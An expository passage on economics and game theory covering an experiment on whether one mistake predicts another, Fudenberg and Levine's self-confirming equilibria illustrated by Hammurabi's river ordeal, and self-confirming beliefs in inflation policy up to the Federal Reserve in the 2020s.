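Some off-path moves had a reason behind them. People were more likely to pick the worse box if its smaller sum was larger than the smaller sum in the better box. For instance, someone choosing between a box with £1.35 and £1.45 and a box with £0.45 and £1.65 might pick the first in case she later took the wrong ball. This would make sense only if she expected to err more than about 18 per cent of the time. The error rate in single-box problems never exceeded 4.44 per cent, which is far too low to justify the precaution.

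### Why one mistake predicts another

After picking the worse box, choosers took the smaller sum 10.3 percentage points more often than when they saw only one box. The estimate is based on about 340 off-path moves and has a standard error of 2.9 points. The worse box often had the smaller gap between its sums, which makes mistakes more likely, but the 4.44 per cent ceiling means this can explain only about 2 of the 10 points.

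Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the rise to selection. People don't become careless by picking the worse box, but careless people are more likely to pick it, so they make up a larger share of those who do. To describe this, the researchers fitted a simple model, called a logit model, in which the probability of taking the smaller sum l instead of the larger sum h is

1 / (1 + exp((h − l)(1 − λ)/λ)).

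Here exp is the exponential function, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures a person's carelessness. As λ approaches 0, the person always takes the larger sum, and as it approaches 1, she picks at random.

Suppose that 95 per cent of people are careful, with λ = 0.1, and 5 per cent are careless, with λ = 0.5. (These figures are invented.) When a mistake costs 60p, careful people make it 0.45 per cent of the time and careless people 35 per cent. Overall, 2.2 per cent of choices are mistakes. But careless people make about 81 per cent of these mistakes, so someone who has just made a 60p mistake has a 29 per cent chance of making another.

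A smaller mistake is weaker evidence that a person is careless. In this example, careful people would make a 10p mistake 29 per cent of the time and careless people 48 per cent. Seeing someone make one therefore raises the probability that she is careless only from 5 to 8 per cent, and the probability that she next makes a 60p mistake only to about 3 per cent.

The data show both effects. Choosers who made more mistakes with single boxes also picked the worse box more often (a correlation of 0.64) and then took the smaller sum more often (0.71). An off-path move that gave up 10p raised the rate of later mistakes by about 2.5 percentage points, and one that gave up £1 raised it by about 23. The fitted model exaggerates the effect, predicting a mistake rate of 36 per cent after an off-path move, nearly three times the actual rate. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to having few choices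 from which to estimate each person's λ.

### How little the predictors learned

The predictors also expected a higher rate of mistakes after an off-path move, but only by 4.3 points. They thought a person who had picked the worse box was 1.3 times as likely to take the smaller sum as someone facing a single box, but the person was actually more than five times as likely.

Even the 4.3 points may overstate what the predictors inferred. Across the possible pairs, the gap between the two sums averages about 40p in the worse box and 89p in the better one, and they expected more mistakes when gaps were small. Going by their forecasts for single boxes, the smaller gaps alone would raise their predictions for the worse box by about 2.4 points.

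To measure the shortfall, Gonçalves and colleagues used Bayes' rule in terms of odds, the probability of a mistake divided by the probability of no mistake:

log(odds after seeing the move) = log(odds before) + w × log(likelihood ratio).

The researchers used the choosers' behaviour to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the first move is from someone about to make a mistake than from someone about to choose well. Bayes' rule gives this evidence a weight w of 1, but the predictors' answers implied a weight of 0.107. With that weight, predictors would multiply the odds of a mistake by only about 1.25 after an off-path move that should multiply them by 8. The predictors' weight was about 0.37 for on-path moves and only 0.09 for off-path moves.

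The predictors may still have reasoned correctly from what they believed. Nobody had told them how mistakes were distributed across people, and the likelihood ratio depends on that. A predictor who wrongly thought that everyone took the smaller sum 14 per cent of the time would be right, given that belief, to learn nothing from an off-path move.

### Predictors who ruled mistakes out

Twenty-nine of the predictors, more than one in eight, assigned probability 0 to the worse box in every round. Gonçalves and colleagues call them perfection believers. The table groups all the predictors by the average probability they assigned to the worse box.

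| Average probability of the worse box | Predictors | Mistakes they expected with one box | Change after an off-path move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 0.5% | −0.1 points |
| Up to 5% | 23 | 2.2% | +0.9 |
| 5–10% | 24 | 4.1% | +4.5 |
| 10–20% | 60 | 9.9% | +4.2 |
| 20–30% | 52 | 22.1% | +7.8 |
| 30–40% | 24 | 30.6% | +6.3 |
| Over 40% | 13 | 42.2% | +3.2 |

The perfection believers treated an off-path move as players do under belief in future rationality, where Bob keeps expecting sensible choices no matter how Ann has surprised him. They still expected almost no mistakes, although the actual rate was nearly 13 per cent. The two groups at the top of the table predicted the rate of mistakes with one box to within 2 points, but they changed their predictions least after a surprise. People who almost never see a mistake may have had little chance to learn what to infer from one.

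Their answers may also reflect Siniscalchi's problem with bets. A predictor who is sure that nobody picked the worse box may think his answer about its balls will never affect his pay, and so repeat his earlier forecast without thinking about it. The experiment does not separate this from a considered belief that the mistake was a fluke, though either way he did not revise his view of the choosers.

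### Treating a deviation as an isolated mistake

Gonçalves and colleagues quote a textbook in which Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green justify sequential rationality by treating a deviation as an "extremely unlikely 'mistake' that is unlikely to occur again". In the experiment, about seven in eight choices after an off-path move were still correct, so another mistake was unlikely, but much more likely than before. Selten's trembles rule out this increase, because a player who slips at one point is no more likely to slip at the next.

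Whether the difference matters depends on the payoffs. In McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game, Bob should pass if he thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance, about 14 per cent, that Ann will pass again. If Ann erred like these choosers, the average rate of 13 per cent would be just too low for him to pass. After a first mistake that cost £1, the rate would be about 25 per cent, and he should pass. This supports Binmore's view that Bob should treat a surprising move as evidence, at least for real people. It doesn't refute theories about perfectly rational players, who are never careless.

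The comparison with Bob is only an illustration, because the choosers had no opponent. Their choices didn't affect anyone else's payoff and nobody would respond to them, so they had no reason to be generous, build a reputation or send a signal. Gonçalves and colleagues designed the experiment this way so that an off-path move would clearly be a mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show how people decide whether a move was a mistake or had a motive like these, or how much weight they would give a mistake if they had to act on their conclusion.

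In games with opponents, it may be unclear which moves are off the path. Gonçalves and colleagues note that players may expect a different equilibrium from the one the researcher has in mind, so a move the researcher considers normal may surprise them.

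## Hammurabi's river ordeal: false beliefs that play never tests

The predictors in the box experiment underestimated how often one mistake follows another, perhaps because they had seldom seen it happen. A whole society can hold a false belief for the same reason. The second law in the code of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, requires a man accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he drowns, his accuser takes his house. If he survives, he is judged innocent, the accuser is put to death, and the accused takes the accuser's house. According to Töyräänvuori, in *Trial by Water through the Ages*, trial by water, now best known from European witch trials, first appears in Near Eastern texts written between 2200 and 1550 BC.

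The law seems to assume that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, the economists Fudenberg and Levine (2006) call such an objectively false belief a superstition and ask why the Babylonians needed one so elaborate. If people would believe this about a river, their rulers could have told them that lightning strikes criminals and done without witnesses and judges. Fudenberg and Levine answer that anyone tempted by crime can test the belief about lightning by committing one, whereas the belief about the river matters only after somebody else has committed a crime.

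### The river game

Suppose Ann can stay honest, in which case she and Bob both get 0, or commit a crime, which is worth 2 to her. If she commits it, Bob is the only witness and has to accuse somebody. He can accuse Ann or falsely accuse an enemy, which is worth 2 to him. Whoever he accuses leaps into the river and drowns half the time, guilty or not. If the accused survives, Bob dies. Dying costs either of them 10. (These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the conditions in Fudenberg and Levine's model.)

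If Bob tells the truth, Ann gets 2 − 5 = −3 on average and he gets −5. If he lies, she keeps her 2 and he gets 2 − 5 = −3, so lying is better for him and Ann gains from her crime. But Bob believes the innocent never drown, so he expects to get 2 − 10 = −8 if he lies.

| | Ann gets | Bob gets | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann commits a crime and Bob accuses her | −3 | −5 | −5 |
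| Ann commits a crime and Bob accuses his enemy | 2 | −3 | −8 |

Bob would tell the truth, so Ann commits no crime. He is wrong only about the last row. If Ann did commit a crime, he would accuse her and learn only that the guilty drown about half the time, which he already believed. He would have to lie to learn what happens to the innocent. He would tell the truth even if he were not certain that they survive. If he thinks they survive with probability s, his expected payoff from lying is 2 − 10s, so he tells the truth as long as s is above 0.7.

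Suppose there is no river, and Ann believes lightning strikes every criminal. She expects −8 from a crime and stays honest. If lightning actually kills one person in a thousand, criminal or not, a single crime would almost certainly show her she was wrong.

A court that always punished Ann when Bob accused her, and never punished Bob, would also fail. Bob would get 2 from lying and 0 from telling the truth. He could work this out from the rules alone, so he would lie and Ann would commit the crime. The river deters crime because it puts Bob at risk and he wrongly believes that honesty reduces the risk.

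### Equilibria with false beliefs

In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine defined in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), each player does the best he can given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything on the path but can be wrong about anything off it. Ann staying honest because she fears lightning fits this definition, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would gain nearly 2 by committing a crime.

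Honesty in the river game is a Nash equilibrium. Ann is right about what Bob would do, and his plan does not lower his payoff while she stays honest. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because subgame perfection assumes that Bob knows the river's true odds, and he would then lie. The market-entry equilibrium in which the chain threatens to fight is not subgame perfect either, but the chain would drop its threat as soon as a trader entered, whereas Bob would carry out his plan.

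Fudenberg and Levine's subgame-confirmed equilibrium captures this difference. It is a Nash equilibrium in which, after any single departure from the path, play from there on is a self-confirming equilibrium of the subgame. The chain's threat fails this requirement, while Bob's truthful accusation meets it because nothing that follows the accusation contradicts his beliefs.

This concept differs from subgame perfection even in games without chance events. In a game from *Superstition and Rational Learning*, three players move in turn, and each can pass or end the game by dropping out.

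| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann drops out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob drops out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol drops out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody drops out | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Carol would pass, since 2 is more than 1. By backward induction Bob and Ann pass too, and everyone gets 2. But suppose Bob wrongly thinks that Carol would drop out. He would then drop out himself, and Ann, who correctly expects this, drops out first. Even if she passed by mistake, Bob would take his 1 and never see what Carol would have done. If instead Bob would pass but Ann wrongly thinks he would drop out, she could discover her error by passing once.

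| What the players would do | Self-confirming | Nash | Subgame-confirmed | Subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann drops out, Bob and Carol pass | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ann and Bob drop out, Carol passes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why patient people leave some beliefs untested

Fudenberg and Levine derive these results from a model of learning. In a large population, newcomers steadily replace the oldest members, and everyone plays against random strangers in each period. People see only how their own games end. They start with the beliefs they were raised with but give some probability to every alternative. If they are patient, they may accept a loss now to learn something they can use later, as patient senders did when they tried beer.

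In the lightning game, young people try a few crimes, find that this makes them no more likely to be struck, and keep committing them. In the river game, they also try crimes but meet truthful witnesses, learn that crime brings −3 on average, and stop. If lives are long, most people at any time have finished experimenting, so crimes are rare and a witness seldom has a chance to lie.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the river ignores guilt and a 90 per cent chance that the innocent always survive. He expects a lie to bring 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × (−8) = −7.5, which is 2.5 worse than telling the truth. If he learned that the river ignores guilt, he would gain 2 from each later crime he witnessed. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a crime in every period, those gains would be worth 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198, or 19.8 given the 10 per cent chance that the river ignores guilt. A single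 lie would reveal this only half the time, when the innocent man drowned, which halves the expected gain to 9.9. That is still more than 2.5, so Bob would try a lie. If he witnesses a crime only once in 100 periods, the expected gain is only about 0.2 even if a single lie is certain to reveal how the river works, so he never lies.

Ann can commit a crime in any period, so she is in the first situation and Bob is in the second. Patient people therefore test beliefs one step off the path but may not test those two steps off it. Fudenberg and Levine proved that as lives become very long, and people then become very patient, play can settle only on Nash equilibria. In games where everyone sees every move and nobody moves twice, play can settle on the outcome of any subgame-confirmed equilibrium that meets some technical conditions. This result is for suitable initial beliefs, so it shows that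 the belief about the river can last, but not that it must. Play can also settle on crime and false accusations.

### What would expose the river

The argument depends on crimes being rare. If people committed crimes at a fixed rate for other reasons, a sufficiently patient witness would eventually lie to see what happened. With one crime per 100 periods, Bob would lie if his discount factor were above about 0.9996. If people made every possible move at some fixed rate, they would learn what follows each move, and the superstition could not last.

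Fudenberg and Levine admit that their game is only loosely based on the code. They leave out criminals who accuse others of their own crimes, because such people could create as many chances to lie as they wanted. They also treat each player as something like a family or gang, since a person who drowns learns nothing. If witnesses could stay silent, Fudenberg and Levine would also have to assume that letting a criminal escape hurts witnesses more than the risk of accusing him. With the numbers above, Bob would have to lose more than 5 by letting the criminal escape.

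Another weakness is that people in the model learn only from their own games. If townspeople remembered who had drowned and later discovered that some of them were innocent, they could learn about the river without anyone deciding to experiment. But an accuser who had lied successfully would have good reason to keep quiet.

Laboratory games offer some evidence that untested beliefs lose players money. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) separates knowing losses, which a player could recognise from what he has seen, from unknowing losses, which he could discover only by trying something else. In ultimatum games, responders who reject low offers lose money knowingly, while proposers who offer more than necessary lose it unknowingly. The proposers lost three to five times as much as the responders. In centipede games, players who ended the game too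 early lost seven times as much as the altruists who gave money away at the end. But most participants play only about ten rounds, and it takes several attempts to estimate how often others will reject an offer, so they have little reason to experiment.

### Mistaken policies that expose themselves

Governments also have to guess what would happen under policies they have not tried. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in the data under one policy may disappear when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

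Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a peasant who can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The ruler takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war comes half the time. Planting brings the peasant 1.5 on average, so he plants, and the ruler averages 2.5. An adviser who studies the records finds that low taxes raise 1 and high taxes raise 4, and recommends high taxes every year. Under that policy, the peasant eats his seed and the ruler collects nothing.

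This mistake produces evidence that exposes it. If a false belief instead keeps the ruler from trying a good policy, no such evidence appears. Fudenberg and Levine compared the two kinds of error by simulating a policymaker who can keep a familiar policy worth 0 or try a new one that brings 1 or −1 each time. The table shows the share of time the policymaker used the better policy, with later periods given less weight.

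| Expected value of the new policy | True value | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 51% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the policymaker tries the bad policy and gradually abandons it. In the last two, she either never tries the good policy or tries it and may permanently abandon it after a few unlucky results. Patience can therefore make excessive pessimism less harmful than excessive optimism, but only if she is patient enough to try the good policy.

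### A government that confirms its own mistake

Thomas Sargent used self-confirming equilibrium to study American inflation in his 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online lecture based on the book, works through an example. Unemployment averages 5 per cent and falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + a random shock.

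People come to expect whatever inflation the government usually aims for, so aiming higher doesn't lower average unemployment. The government wants to minimise unemployment² + inflation², so its best policy would be to aim for zero inflation. Leaving aside random variation, the sum would then be 5² + 0² = 25.

However, the government believes in a fixed trade-off, unemployment = 10 − inflation. It expects zero inflation to bring 10 per cent unemployment, a loss of 100, and 5 per cent inflation to bring 5 per cent unemployment, a loss of 50. It expects no other target to give a lower loss, so it aims for 5 per cent inflation.

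The data then support the government's belief. People expect 5 per cent inflation, and unemployment averages 5 per cent, as the government predicted. Actual inflation varies a little around the target, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. When the government fits a line to these data, it finds unemployment = 10 − inflation again. It would learn the truth from a long period in which people expected zero inflation, but its own policy keeps them expecting 5 per cent.

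The result also depends on how the government fits the line. In this calculation it predicts unemployment from inflation. If it predicts inflation from unemployment instead, the random shocks to unemployment weaken the slope, and the government concludes that unemployment = 25 − 2 × inflation, so that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. It then aims for 10 per cent inflation. Average unemployment is still 5 per cent, as the new line predicts. Two governments with the same goals and the same economy can therefore settle on different policies, each consistent with its own data.

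A fixed equilibrium cannot explain why American inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. In Sargent's account, the government keeps re-estimating the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, giving recent data more weight. Occasionally the trade-off appears to vanish and the government lowers inflation, but it later drifts back towards its old belief. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimated how these beliefs changed and found that by the 1980s they had shifted enough to account for the fall in inflation under Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker.

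*A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) shows that a central bank could also keep inflation at zero because it wrongly believes that there is no trade-off to exploit. The paper compares such policymakers to someone who bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls, and learns only whether she has won. If she always bets on green, she wins 39 per cent of the time. Because that is more than a third, she may conclude that green is the most common colour, although black would win half the time. She can test black at little cost, but a central bank has no such option. Battigalli and colleagues point out that large experiments on an economy can be very costly, and small ones may reveal little about the economy as a whole.

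### The Federal Reserve in the 2020s

American inflation began to surge in early 2021, but the Federal Reserve did not raise interest rates until March 2022, and inflation reached 9.1 per cent that June, according to Menon in *Learning and Anchoring*. Reis (2026) calculates that from the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, prices rose 10 percentage points more than the Fed's target implied.

Sargent and Noah Williams suggest that the Fed was slow because of what it had learned from its own success. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reconstructs part of their argument with public data. Each quarter, an artificial Fed estimates how much of last quarter's inflation carries over into the current one, and how strongly inflation responds when the economy runs above or below capacity. It then chooses the interest rate that would be best if those estimates always held. By 2019, it estimated that inflation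 faded quickly and responded little to the state of the economy. A surge would therefore seem likely to end by itself, and reducing inflation would seem to require a large slowdown.

The rates this procedure recommends have a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates from 1991 to 2025. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because each quarter's calculation starts from the rate the Fed set in the previous quarter and penalises abrupt changes. QuantEcon also stops updating the estimates in 2020 and 2021, when the data were extreme, so the artificial Fed could not learn from the first year of the surge. A more informative comparison is with an artificial Fed that keeps its estimates from 2000 but is otherwise the same. It recommends rates well above 4 per cent before the real Fed had moved.

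Past policy may have produced the later estimates. In Sargent and Williams's theoretical argument, inflation fades faster when the central bank responds to it more strongly. With QuantEcon's illustrative numbers, about 85 per cent of inflation carries over to the next quarter if the bank raises interest rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and about 50 per cent if it raises them by 3. Under some further conditions, a stronger response also makes inflation look less sensitive to the state of the economy. A bank that has always responded strongly can therefore mistake the effects of its policy for permanent features of inflation. The Kansas City Fed also concludes from Sargent and Williams that policymakers should treat short-lived inflation as a result of their policy, not as a given.

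This belief was self-confirming only while the Fed kept responding strongly. When it waited in 2021, it tried the policy it was wrong about, as the ruler did by taxing the peasant heavily every year. Once QuantEcon's artificial Fed resumes updating in 2022, its estimate of how much inflation carries over jumps back towards 100 per cent and it recommends higher rates. Sargent and Williams acknowledge that the Fed may instead have kept rates low for fiscal reasons. Both explanations fit the same path of interest rates, so the rates alone cannot show which is right.
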